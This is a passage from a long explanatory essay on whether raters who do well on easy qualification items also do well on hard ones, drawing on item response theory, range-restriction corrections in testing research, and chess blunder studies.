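The two kinds of evidence are compatible because factor analysis describes how people differ, not which steps they take. If the people who find the abstract rules are also the quickest and most accurate with the simple ones, a single factor will describe everybody's scores even though the hard items need an extra step. In an extreme example from Hattie, ten items test ten different abilities, each at the level of one school grade, and ten average pupils, one from each grade, take the test. The items will very probably form a perfect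 single scale, which one could call development. Performance on the easy items would rank these pupils correctly on the hard ones, but it would be useless for ranking pupils within a grade. Similarly, a quiz that worked when a requester tested it on a mixed crowd may not work on a more uniform one.

### Items that mislead better raters

If hard items require an extra ability, the link between accuracy on easy and hard items weakens, but a misleading item can reverse it. In the two-parameter model, discrimination $a$ is normally positive, which means that raters with more ability are more likely to answer correctly. If $a$ is −1 and the item's difficulty is 0, a rater with an ability of −1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a rater with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance. Exam writers who see negative discrimination usually check the answer key first, since a wrong key produces this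 pattern. If the key is correct, the likely cause is a misleading cue that only better-informed people notice.

Suppose a proof applies a famous theorem in a case where the theorem's conditions don't hold. A rater who has never heard of the theorem guesses and is right half the time. A mathematics student who recognises the theorem tends to approve the proof without checking the conditions, and might be right only 25% of the time. A specialist checks the conditions and is right 90% of the time. (These percentages are invented.) The item's discrimination is negative between novices and students but positive between students and specialists, so the same qualification test could do harm in one pool of raters and good in another.

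A few misleading items won't overturn a ranking of raters. Suppose better raters lead by 20 percentage points on ordinary hard items and trail by 30 on misleading ones. Their overall lead disappears only when 40% of the hard items are misleading. Researchers have found chess positions in which stronger players err more often than weaker ones, so such items do exist, but how common they are will vary by task.

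On questions that the majority gets wrong, the best-informed people may still be right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) gives an example: is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Someone who knows nothing about Pennsylvania would do better than most people by tossing a coin, so accuracy on this question first falls and then rises as people learn more.

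Their remedy is to ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" gets more votes than people predict on average. If 35% say no and the average prediction was 25%, the method picks "no", even though most people said yes. This can find the right answer to a hard item without gold labels, but only if some of the raters know the answer and realise that most others don't.

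### Diligence and knowledge

For many rating tasks, the most plausible explanation for a second ability is that easy items mainly measure diligence and hard ones mainly measure knowledge. People who get an easy item wrong have often misread it, clicked too fast or stopped paying attention, whereas people who get a hard item wrong often don't know enough.

A simple model shows how much this would matter. Suppose a rater clicks at random on a share $s$ of two-choice items. On the rest, the rater always gets easy items right and gets hard ones right with probability $K$. Accuracy is then $1 - s/2$ on easy items and $K - s(K - 0.5)$ on hard ones. Here are four kinds of rater.

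| Rater | $s$ | $K$ | Correct on easy items | Correct on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, knows little | 2% | 55% | 99% | 54.9% |
| Careless, knows little | 10% | 55% | 95% | 54.5% |
| Careful, knows a lot | 2% | 80% | 99% | 79.4% |
| Careless, knows a lot | 10% | 80% | 95% | 77.0% |

Carelessness lowers accuracy on hard items only slightly, because a rater who is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. If the four kinds of rater are equally common, true accuracy on easy items correlates with true accuracy on hard items at only .06. Keeping only the careful raters would raise average accuracy on hard items from 66.5% to 67.2%, while keeping only the knowledgeable ones would raise it to 78.2%. A longer easy quiz wouldn't help, because this correlation is already based on each rater's exact accuracy on easy items.

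The result depends on diligence and knowledge being unrelated, and they may not be. Conscientious people may have learned more, or experts may find easy items tedious and rush through them. If the two traits are positively correlated in a pool of raters, an easy quiz will predict rank on hard items even though it measures diligence rather than knowledge. That link would be easy to break. For instance, paying a bonus for each correct easy item would make everyone careful without increasing their knowledge.

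Psychometricians have models for separating these causes. *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices* (2022), a study of the children's version of the test, evaluates guessing and carelessness with a four-parameter model:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The floor $c$ allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling $d$, when it is below 1, allows for slips by people who know the answer. In the usual version, both are properties of the item. To measure diligence, an analyst would have to estimate a separate ceiling for each rater, which requires many answers per rater.

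### Data that would settle it

The most direct check is to give the same raters both kinds of item and correct the correlation between their scores for unreliability. In the earlier pool of raters with a single ability, 20 easy and 20 hard items gave an observed correlation of .27, which the correction raised to about .94. In the pool of careful and careless raters, tests of the same length would give an observed correlation of about .02 and a corrected one of .06. Only the second pool has two separate traits, although both observed correlations are low enough to suggest that the quiz predicts accuracy on hard items poorly.

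However, the correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation. If a researcher tested 200 raters from the one-ability pool, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation would run from about .5 to well above 1, which is nearly useless. With 2,000 raters, it would start at about .8. A study with fewer raters needs longer tests or slightly harder easy items.

Intermediate correlations take judgement to interpret. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* (2019) reports a corrected correlation of .70 between a number-series test and five Raven's items. It treats this as acceptable evidence that both measure reasoning, but the two share only 49% of their variance. A requester who found a correlation of .70 between easy and hard rating items could use accuracy on the easy items as a guide to how raters rank on the hard ones, but would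 also have good reason to investigate the variance the two sets don't share.

A high coefficient alpha, the most common estimate of a test's reliability, is not good evidence that the test's items measure one thing, though researchers sometimes offer it as such. Hattie describes a ten-item test that Green and colleagues built in 1977 from five independent factors, which had an alpha of .81. Hattie recommends instead fitting a two- or three-parameter logistic model with one ability and looking at the size of the errors that remain.

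An analyst can also fit a model with two abilities and see whether it predicts held-out answers better. A common form is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}}$$

where each rater has two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ show how much the item draws on each, and $d$ now sets the item's difficulty. The analyst can let easy items draw only on $\theta_1$ and hard items on both, and estimate the correlation between the abilities directly. In this form, plenty of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. That is doubtful when a hard item needs a particular fact or step, as the last Raven's items do. In that case it makes more sense to multiply two probabilities, one for handling the routine part of the item and one for managing the extra step.

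These methods need several hard items of each kind. If a test contains one hard item about law, one about chemistry and one about programming, the special knowledge each requires doesn't show up in the correlations, because no other item shares it. Hattie recounts that in the 1950s the psychometrician James Lumsden made this point about tests of reasoning, where items that each need a different special skill can look as if they measure a single ability. A handful of assorted hard gold items can therefore make easy and hard work look more alike to a requester than they are.

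## Why does a qualification test predict less once it has been used to select raters?

Even if easy and hard items draw on the same ability, a qualification test will correlate less with later accuracy among the raters who passed it than among everyone who applied. This effect is called range restriction, and it affects most of the checks a requester is likely to make, because usually only the raters who passed do any work.

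If applicants' quiz scores and their accuracy on hard items correlate at .50, a scatter plot with quiz scores along the bottom and accuracy up the side shows a broad oval of dots that tilts upwards. Rejecting the low scorers removes the left half of the plot. The remaining dots rise at the same rate and scatter just as widely around the trend. But the remaining applicants' quiz scores differ less, so the trend accounts for less of the variation in their accuracy, and the correlation is weaker.

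To put a number on this, measure both variables in standard deviations. The trend line then has a slope of $r$, and the scatter around it has a variance of $1 - r^2$. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of quiz scores after selection divided by the standard deviation before. Among the raters who remain, the trend contributes a variance of only $r^2u^2$, so the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

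The next table works this out for $r = .50$, assuming that quiz scores follow a bell curve.

| Applicants kept | $u$ | Correlation among those kept | Their average accuracy on hard items, in standard deviations above all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | .50 | 0 |
| Top 90% | .84 | .44 | 0.10 |
| Top half | .60 | .33 | 0.40 |
| Top tenth | .41 | .23 | 0.88 |

Relying more heavily on the test to select raters improves the pool more but makes the test seem less predictive afterwards. A correlation of .23 among admitted raters is therefore weak evidence that the test was useless.

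### What happens when everyone is let in

Researchers can seldom observe how people who failed a selection test would have performed, but *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range* (Wiberg and Sundström, 2009) reports a case where they could. Swedish learner drivers must normally get at least 52 of 65 questions right in a theory test before they can take the practical test. For six months in 2006, the Swedish Road Administration let 2,254 people take the practical test whatever their theory result. Among all of them, the theory score correlated at −.28 with the number of faults in the practical test (negative because good drivers have fewer faults). Among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test, the correlation was only −.12.

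The theory test is more closely related to driving than one would conclude from the −.12 alone. Of those who passed it, 70% also passed the practical test, while the published pass rates imply that only about 44% of those who failed it did.

Wiberg and Sundström summarise a more dramatic case, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike described in 1949. The American air force admitted everyone who took its selection test to training. The test correlated at .64 with later performance across the whole group, but at .18 among those the air force would normally have admitted. That drop is too large for range restriction alone to explain. If the scores followed a bell curve, the formula gives a drop this large only if the air force would normally have admitted fewer than one candidate in ten thousand. Chance or a curved relationship between scores and performance probably also contributed.

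When nobody has let the failures in, researchers run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants:

$$r = \frac{r'/u}{\sqrt{1 - r'^2 + r'^2/u^2}}$$

Karl Pearson derived the correction formula in 1903, but psychologists know it as Thorndike's case 2. For the Swedish drivers, selection had cut the standard deviation of theory scores from 6.28 to 3.05. The formula changes the correlation from −.12 to −.24, which is much closer to the true −.28. Wiberg and Sundström also tried estimating the missing practical results from the rest of the data, and this gave −.28.

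The formula assumes that the trend is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same at every score. Wiberg and Sundström cite evidence that the corrected figure is usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one even when these assumptions fail. For an easy quiz, though, the corrected figure may still be far off. Suppose that 20% of applicants click at random, averaging 10 out of 20 on the quiz and 50% on hard items. The other 80% average 19 on the quiz and 65% on hard items. Among this 80%, quiz scores are unrelated to accuracy on hard items, which has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In the whole pool, the quiz then correlates at about .60 with accuracy on hard items. With a pass mark of 16, nearly all the random clickers fail, and the correlation among those who pass is practically zero. The corrected correlation is practically zero too, because the formula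 extends the flat trend among those who passed to lower scores, where the real trend is steep.

That quiz was useful, since it raised average accuracy on hard items from 62% to 65%, but it can't help the requester choose among the raters who passed. A requester who understood range restriction but forgot about this possibility might make the opposite mistake and keep giving the hardest work to the highest scorers, assuming the quiz must still be informative.

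### Why scores fall after selection

Selecting people on a noisy score also makes them look better than they are. Those who score highest tend to be both able and lucky, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next test. This is called regression to the mean. If a test has reliability $R$ and the population mean is $m$, people who score $x$ the first time will average

$$m + R(x - m)$$

on a second version. The Swedish theory test had an estimated reliability of .76, so people who scored ten points above average would be only about 7.6 points above average on a retest.

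Short quizzes for raters can be much less reliable. In the earlier pool of raters with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, those who got a perfect 20 on the easy quiz would average 19.5 on another one, barely above the pool's average of 19.4. Scores regress further on hard items. Raters who scored 18 out of 20 on a hard quiz would average 14.7 on the next, because even the best raters have a true accuracy of only 75% on them.

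The qualifying score overstates how accurate admitted raters are even on items like those on the test, so a requester should expect accuracy to fall afterward even if the work is no harder and nobody gets bored. Before attributing a fall in accuracy to harder items, the requester could give admitted raters a second test of the same kind and use that score as the baseline.

### Admission on either of two strengths

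Range restriction weakens a correlation, but selection on two traits can create a negative correlation where none existed. If half of 1,000 applicants are careful, half are knowledgeable, and the two traits are unrelated, then 250 people have both traits, 250 have neither, and 250 have each trait alone. A requester who admits anyone with at least one trait takes 750 people. All the careless people admitted are knowledgeable, since they would otherwise have been rejected, but only half of the careful ones are. Among those admitted, carefulness and knowledge correlate at −.50. If easy items mainly measure carefulness and hard items mainly measure knowledge, the admitted raters who do best on easy items will tend to do worse on hard ones, although the applicants as a whole showed no such pattern.

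Something similar happens when a requester selects applicants on the sum of a quiz score and, say, a rating of their qualifications. Suppose the two are independent, each correlates at .40 with later accuracy, and the requester admits the top tenth on the sum. Among those admitted, the quiz and the qualifications correlate at −.71, because an applicant with a low score on one needed a high score on the other to get in. The correlation between the quiz and later accuracy falls from .40 among all applicants to .10 among those admitted.

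This is hard to see from the spread of quiz scores, because the admitted raters still have 76% of the original standard deviation. With that figure, Thorndike's case 2 formula would correct a correlation of .10 to only .13. Case 2 is meant for direct selection, where the test score alone decides who gets in, and Wiberg and Sundström note that it underestimates validity when selection is indirect. Zimmermann et al. (2017) describe the same problem in student admissions that combine several criteria.

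### The dispute over corrections

Industrial psychologists agree on the formulas but disagree about what value of $u$ to put into them. An observed correlation of .30 becomes .42 if $u$ is .67, but only .33 if $u$ is .90.

In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that for decades their field had corrected too much for the effects of selection. Few studies report how much selection narrowed the range of scores, so researchers combining many studies in a meta-analysis usually took the average narrowing from those that did and applied it to all of them. But those figures came mostly from predictive studies, in which employers test applicants and measure their performance later. About 80% of the studies being corrected were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually hired those people on some other basis, so selection should have narrowed the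 range of their scores on the new test only slightly.

With fewer corrections and some newer data, the average validity of unstructured interviews fell from .38 to .19 and that of integrity tests from .41 to .31. Even the reduced figure of .31 for general mental ability may be too high, because Sackett and colleagues report a later meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that estimated it at .23. When nobody knows how restricted a sample is, they recommend making no correction, because they prefer a modest underestimate to a large overestimate.

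Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but only when the test correlates above about .70 with whatever the employer used to select applicants and the employer hired no more than about one in ten. Their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, supports correcting for restriction whenever the necessary information is available. Another commentary, *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, criticizes them for assuming low restriction in concurrent studies instead of measuring it.

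The critics have a point about indirect selection. If a test correlates at .50 with the basis for hiring, each predicts performance at .40, and the employer takes the top tenth on that basis, the test's correlation with performance falls to .28 among those hired. The formula for direct selection would give .36, because $u$ is .89, which suggests little restriction of range.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, add that a 1980 review of clerical jobs found similar observed validity in predictive (.23) and concurrent (.21) studies, which suggests similar range restriction in both. This evidence is indirect, because the two kinds of study also differ in other ways, such as how hard people try. Cucina and Hayes make a stronger point about performance measures by citing a set of older studies in which mental ability tests correlated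 .27 with supervisors' ratings but .49 with hands-on tests of the work, before any correction for range restriction. A rater's accuracy against known answers is more like a hands-on test than a supervisor's opinion, so the lower validity figures for employment tests may understate the validity of rater screening.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also found overcorrection, but for a different reason. They analysed 649 validity coefficients for mental ability tests and found that researchers had compared employees with the whole working population instead of with recent applicants for the same kind of job. Applicants have become more alike, which Steel and Fariborzi attribute to rising education, and corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. A platform that recruits only people with doctorates has similarly narrowed its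 pool before anyone takes a quiz, so the relevant $u$ compares the raters it admits with its applicants, not with the general public.

### Graduate admissions

All of these problems arose in a debate over physics doctorates in the United States. Many programmes ask applicants for scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which has general quantitative and verbal sections and a separate physics test. In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) studied 3,962 students who entered 24 programmes between 2000 and 2010. They used GRE scores, undergraduate grades, demographic details and programme rank to predict who would finish. Grades were a statistically significant predictor in all four groups analysed, the quantitative score was significant in two, and the physics and verbal scores were significant in none.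 Among Americans, students at the 90th percentile in physics were only about 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th. Miller and colleagues concluded that the tests predict completion poorly and that relying on them shuts out women and some minorities. Women made up 20% of Americans taking the physics test but only 11% of those scoring above 700. About a quarter of programmes publicised a minimum score close to that level.

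Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, accused Miller and colleagues of elementary statistical errors, including range restriction and a bias from comparing students within bands of programme rank. A student with low scores who gets into a top programme probably had other strengths, such as research experience or strong references. Within a band, low scores therefore go with strengths that the model doesn't include, which hides some of the test's predictive value. But Miller and colleagues had a reason to include rank. Top programmes may give students more help, and a model without rank could attribute the effects of that help to test scores. Rank is partly a result of high scores and may also be a cause of completion, so the regression could be biased with or without rank.

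Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*, fitted a model without the bands and got almost the same estimate for the physics test. But that model measured each student's score relative to their own programme's average, so it still compared students with their classmates and doesn't remove the bias that Weissman described.

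To assess range restriction, the response compares the middle half of the students with the middle half of all aspiring physicists who took each test. On the physics test, the middle half of the students spanned 43 percentile points, against 49 for all test takers, so the range narrowed little. But scores can stay widely spread while the correlation falls sharply, as the example of the quiz and the qualifications shows. On the quantitative section, the middle half of the students spanned 10 points, against 22 for all test takers. The response describes this as about two-thirds of the full range, but it is less than half. For a weak correlation, the case 2 correction is roughly division by $u$, so if the standard deviation shrank as much as this span did, the corrected correlation would be about double the observed one.

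Weissman also objected to treating a statistically insignificant result as evidence of no effect. For Americans, the estimated effect of the physics score on the log odds of finishing was .005 per percentile point, with a standard error of .003. That is compatible with no effect, but also with a 50-point difference in score multiplying the odds of finishing by about 1.7.

A similar objection applies to other studies of selective programmes. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* discusses research at four flagship state universities. Men who dropped out of science and engineering doctorates there had slightly higher average quantitative scores than men who finished (742 against 723 out of 800). Almost nobody in these universities had a low score, so the comparison can't show how low scorers would have done.

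The best evidence comes from a programme that didn't select on the test. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, followed biomedical students at Vanderbilt University whose scores the admissions staff had collected but not consulted. The scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and the study found no association between them and success. Range restriction is a less plausible explanation here, although the staff had still chosen the students on other grounds, and the result may not apply to physics. The physics data support a narrower conclusion than Miller and colleagues drew. Scores did little to predict which admitted students would finish, but the study doesn't establish whether the programmes would have done as well by admitting people without regard to scores.

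Weissman called for a randomised trial. Miller and colleagues replied that such a trial would probably be biased too, because programmes would volunteer for it, and that the effort would be better spent improving conditions for students.

### Keeping data on rejected applicants

A randomised trial is much easier for someone who hires raters than for a physics department. The simplest step is to keep the quiz scores of applicants who fail. The requester can then calculate $u$ directly instead of taking it from other studies, which avoids most of the dispute among industrial psychologists. If anything besides the quiz affected who got in, such as a degree or an interview, the requester should record that for every applicant too, because no correction can account for selection on an unrecorded factor.

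The requester still can't tell from scores alone how the rejected applicants would have done on hard items. To find out, the requester can admit a small random share of them, pay them as usual, and give them the same hard gold items as everyone else. Their other labels can be left out of the finished data.

In the invented pool with 20% random clickers, about 200 of every 1,000 applicants fail. Suppose the requester admits 20 of them at random and each answers 20 hard gold items. Their accuracy would average about 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, against 65% for the raters who passed. That difference would be clear evidence that the quiz works, which the requester could not get from the 800 who passed, however many items they answered. To estimate the correlation for the whole pool, the requester would count each of the 20 ten times, because each represents ten applicants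 who failed.

The same applies to raters whom a platform later removes for missing too many hidden gold items. Discarding their judgements protects the labels but loses the record of what they got wrong, so a requester who wants to know whether the screening works should save a copy of them first.

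## Do chess players who err less in easy positions err less in hard ones?

Researchers who study chess have correct answers to hard items and records of weak performers whom no qualification test has screened out, both of which requesters seldom have. Regular players also have ratings that summarise their strength. Chess is therefore a good way to test whether people who do better on easy items also do better on hard ones.

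### Solved endgames and rated players

In most chess positions, even the strongest programs can only estimate which move is best. For endgames with six pieces or fewer, however, computers have worked backwards from the final positions and stored the result of perfect play in a database called a tablebase. A move counts as a blunder if it turns a forced win into a draw or a loss, or a forced draw into a loss, and as correct otherwise.

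*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase to grade 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. It left out positions where no legal move could be a blunder, including all lost positions. The amateur games it concentrated on gave each player three minutes for the whole game.

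The players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, in which only differences between players matter. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is the logistic function again, with an opponent in place of an item. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. As Balas (2024) explains in *Science of Chess*, a player's rating then changes by $K$ times the difference between the actual score and the expected one. With $K = 20$, beating someone 400 points weaker earns about 2 points, and losing to them costs about 18. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best are above 2500.

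### Error rates by rating and difficulty

Anderson and colleagues measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, $\beta$, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If seven of ten legal moves are blunders, $\beta$ is 0.7, and someone moving at random would blunder 70% of the time. Real players do much better than that. A simple formula roughly reproduces their error rates by assuming that a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder:

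$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{\beta}{\beta + c(1-\beta)}$$

The best fit was about $c = 15$ for the amateurs and $c = 100$ for the top players, which gives these error rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Skill doesn't explain the whole gap between the columns, because tournament players usually have much more time to think. The formula is Rasch's model in another form, with ability equal to $\ln c$ and difficulty equal to $\ln(\beta/(1-\beta))$. A model with a single ability, which ranks players in the same order at every difficulty, therefore describes the broad pattern fairly well.

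To isolate skill, the study plotted error rates against rating within each group, with a separate curve for each level of blunder potential. Error rates fell as ratings rose, and the curves were almost parallel on a logarithmic scale, so extra rating points cut errors by about the same proportion in easy positions as in hard ones. On average, players who erred less in easy positions also erred less in hard ones.

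Even when a better player errs less by the same proportion in easy and hard positions, skill prevents more errors in the hard ones. Suppose one player errs half as often as another, with error rates of 1% and 2% in easy positions and 10% and 20% in hard ones. Choosing the better player prevents one error per hundred easy decisions and ten per hundred hard ones. As with quiz items, it also takes far fewer hard positions to tell who is better. By the same standard as before, each player would need to face about 100 hard positions, compared with 1,200 easy ones.

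Players did not maintain the same level of accuracy in harder positions. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the weakest players erred less often at any given blunder potential than the strongest did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher, even though a 600-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.97 in a game. Even players rated 2700 erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Knowing only that a player is world-class does not tell us how often that player will err in a hard endgame.

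A prediction exercise in the longer 2017 version of the study supports the same conclusion. Anderson and colleagues took 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a model to identify the blunders. The players' ratings alone gave 55% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while features of the position gave 75%. Adding ratings to those features did not improve the result. Ratings were more useful when the position was held fixed, with an average accuracy of 62% across 25 common positions. Ratings help compare people on the same item, but they are a weak predictor of whether a particular decision is right when the items vary widely in difficulty.

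People can judge difficulty by eye, but imperfectly. In an online quiz, 720 visitors from chess forums were shown pairs of positions and guessed which one the player had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, while the model was right 79% of the time, mostly by using blunder potential. A requester who sorts gold items into easy and hard by eye will probably make some mistakes too.

These results are hard to apply to raters for two reasons. First, few of the positions were hard enough that most players got them wrong. According to the fitted formula, amateurs still find a safe move 62% of the time when 90% of legal moves are blunders. The study is therefore better evidence about how accuracy on easy items relates to accuracy on moderately hard items than on items most people get wrong. Second, blunder potential has no useful equivalent when a rater chooses between two answers, because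 one is always wrong and $\beta$ is always 0.5. Such choices are hard when the wrong answer looks convincing, which blunder potential doesn't measure.

### Positions where stronger players do no better

Some endgame positions occur so often that the researchers could compare thousands of players in exactly the same one. In many of these positions, stronger players blundered less. But in several, which Anderson and colleagues call skill-neutral, the error rate was about the same at every rating. In several others, which they call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In item response theory, these skill-anomalous positions have negative discrimination.

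Deliberate risk-taking doesn't explain the skill-anomalous examples. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was nothing to gain by giving up the win. The researchers also checked whether stronger players were moving too fast. When they kept only moves that took longer than the median of 0.735 seconds, by players with at least ten seconds left, every position stayed in the same category. But 0.735 seconds leaves little time to think, so stronger players could still have been relying on a habit that usually works but fails in these positions.

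Anderson and colleagues compare this pattern to children who first say "spoke", then learn the past-tense rule and say "speaked", and later return to "spoke". They expect that very strong players would handle the anomalous positions well, but had too little data to check. The study doesn't establish how common such positions are, but they can't be common or severe enough to reverse the overall ranking, because average error rates still fell with rating across the range of blunder potential.

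Extreme time pressure also removes most of the advantage of skill. With ten seconds left for the rest of the game, amateurs' error rates ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on the player's rating. As the clock approached zero, the rates converged on about 11%. Raters paid by the item may hurry, so differences in ability that appear on an unhurried quiz could disappear in their work.

The same position can also be harder in some games than in others. In more than 10% of the common positions compared, the blunder rate differed by at least five percentage points depending on which of two moves the opponent had just played. The correct answer was the same either way, but the previous move may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or revealed that the player already misunderstood the position.

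### Why a rating is not an easy test

The near-parallel curves show that players with higher ratings make fewer errors in both easy and hard positions. But a requester wants to know whether individuals who make fewer errors in easy positions also make fewer in hard ones. The study reports averages for players with the same rating and doesn't report the correlation between each player's accuracy in easy and hard positions.

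Individual players' ratings can correlate with their accuracy in both easy and hard positions even if the two accuracies don't correlate with each other. If both correlations with rating were .50, the correlation between the two accuracies could be anywhere from −.50 to 1. If both were .90, it would have to be at least .62. So ratings provide strong evidence that easy accuracy predicts hard accuracy only if they correlate very highly with both.

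A rating is also much more like a long test of mixed difficulty than a quiz of easy items. It comes from whole games, usually against opponents of similar strength, and a player who handles only the easy positions will lose to one who handles the hard ones too. In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas estimate that 50 games can contain 1,500 significant decisions, and they propose rating players on the quality of those decisions rather than on results. The same approach could answer the requester's question directly, by scoring each player's easy and hard decisions separately and checking how well scores on the easy ones predict scores on the hard ones.

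### The Amsterdam Chess Test

Formal chess tests come closer to a qualification test, because everyone answers the same questions. *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2005) introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which 259 players took during a tournament in 1998. Its core is two parallel sets of 40 problems, and players have 30 seconds per problem to choose a move. Each set contains 20 tactical problems, where one move wins an immediate advantage, 10 positional problems about longer-term strategy, and 10 endgames. Other parts measure memory for positions, verbal knowledge of chess, the ability to predict the moves of a real game, and, through a questionnaire, motivation.

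The test predicted Elo ratings well, although Balas notes that some parts predicted them much better than others. The players' ratings had a standard deviation of about 290 points, so range restriction was probably slight.

The positional problems in Blanch and Martínez (2023), *Age and skill in chess*, were harder than the tactical ones. Players solved 33% of the positional problems and 53% of the tactical ones in the first set, and 44% and 60% in the second. The paper's factor analysis implies that scores on the two types correlated at about .63 in the first set and .72 in the second. Correcting for unreliability raises these correlations to about .86 and slightly above 1 (an impossible value that can arise when the estimates are imprecise). Players who were better at the easier type of problem were therefore mostly better at the harder type too.

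This supports rank prediction, but the tactical problems were only moderately easy, and the two types differ in content as well as difficulty. A better check would compare easy and hard problems of the same type, sorted by how many players solved them. R Documentation's *Amsterdam Chess Test (ACT) data* describes a public file of the players' answers and response times for 40 items, which anyone could use for this check.

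Van der Maas and Wagenmakers also scored each correct answer by the number of seconds left on the clock, so solving a problem in 5 seconds earned 25 points and solving it in 25 seconds earned 5. Including response times improved the prediction of ratings, particularly for easy items, probably because nearly everyone eventually solves an easy problem but strong players see the answer sooner.

A requester could time an easy quiz for the same reason, but this could penalise older raters without selecting better ones. Blanch and Martínez found that timed scores on the choose-a-move problems were more closely related to age than plain accuracy was, but no more closely related to rating after allowing for age. Timing could also reward skimming, which is a particularly bad habit for raters who will be looking for subtle errors.

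### Speed, puzzles and the number of chess abilities

A short sample of play can rank chess players very well. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz chess tournaments, in which players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in overall ratings, equivalent to a correlation of .90. The time limit also narrowed the differences between players, though less so among stronger ones. But blitz shortens the time for a full game without making the positions easier, so this doesn't show that easy positions alone would have ranked the players as well.

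Puzzle ratings are closer to test scores because puzzles involve no human opponent. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains that the chess website Lichess rates puzzles and the people who attempt them on a common relative scale. *Do Puzzles Matter?*, by ChessTactics, reports that in a sample drawn from more than 24,000 entrants in a Lichess tournament, puzzle ratings shared 71% to 75% of their variance with ratings in games of various speeds, which means correlations of about .84 to .87. But people earn high puzzle ratings by solving hard puzzles, so these results don't isolate the predictive value of easy ones either.

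Chess players disagree about whether all this reflects one ability. Chess.com, another large site, keeps separate ratings for different speeds because the speeds involve largely different skills, according to its help page *Why are there different ratings in live chess?* In another post, Balas ran a factor analysis of Lichess ratings and found three factors: one for the two fastest kinds of game, one for slow games and puzzles, and one for games of intermediate length. Balas calls the analysis quick and dirty, and separate factors can still be closely correlated. On the Amsterdam test, the main tasks produced a single factor, but the smaller subscales produced four.

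A single rating can predict results well even if players differ in several abilities. In *Beyond ELO*, Oswald (2025) proposed giving each player a list of skill scores and predicting results from a weighted sum of the differences between two players' scores. A commenter pointed out that, with fixed weights, this reduces to the Elo model, since each player's weighted sum is a single number. The ranking of players can change only if the weights change. Chess games draw on a fairly stable mixture of skills, but a rater who moves from easy items to hard ones may need a very different mixture.

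Even a single ability may not show clearly in every item. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), a post about a statistical model of chess decisions, examined positions with two reasonable moves, one better than the other. The chance of choosing the better move rose with rating, but the curve looked like only the lower half of the usual S-shape. It was steepest at a rating of about 3500, far above any human's. The post concludes that the logistic law of item response theory fails for chess, but a logistic item that was very hard for everyone would produce a similar curve over the human range. On such items, the same rating gap makes a larger difference to the chance of choosing the better move among strong players than among weak ones.

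### Feedback and a shared scale

Chess players find out whether they won, often within minutes. Nobody can dispute the result, and over many games it reflects hard decisions as well as easy ones. It is still imperfect feedback because, as Regan and Biswas observe, someone can win a badly played game thanks to the opponent's blunder. Players can also go over a lost game with a computer and find the mistake. Someone who practises is therefore likely to improve at both easy and hard positions, which helps keep the two skills correlated.

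A rater who approves a flawed proof usually isn't told. Requesters can use visible gold to give raters feedback on items with known answers, but not on items nobody can check. Months of easy work might therefore make a rater faster and more careful without improving their judgement on hard items. These chess studies can't show how much the link between easy and hard performance depends on feedback, because they include no players who never learned their results. Still, the lack of feedback on hard items is a plausible reason to expect weaker transfer in rating work than in chess.

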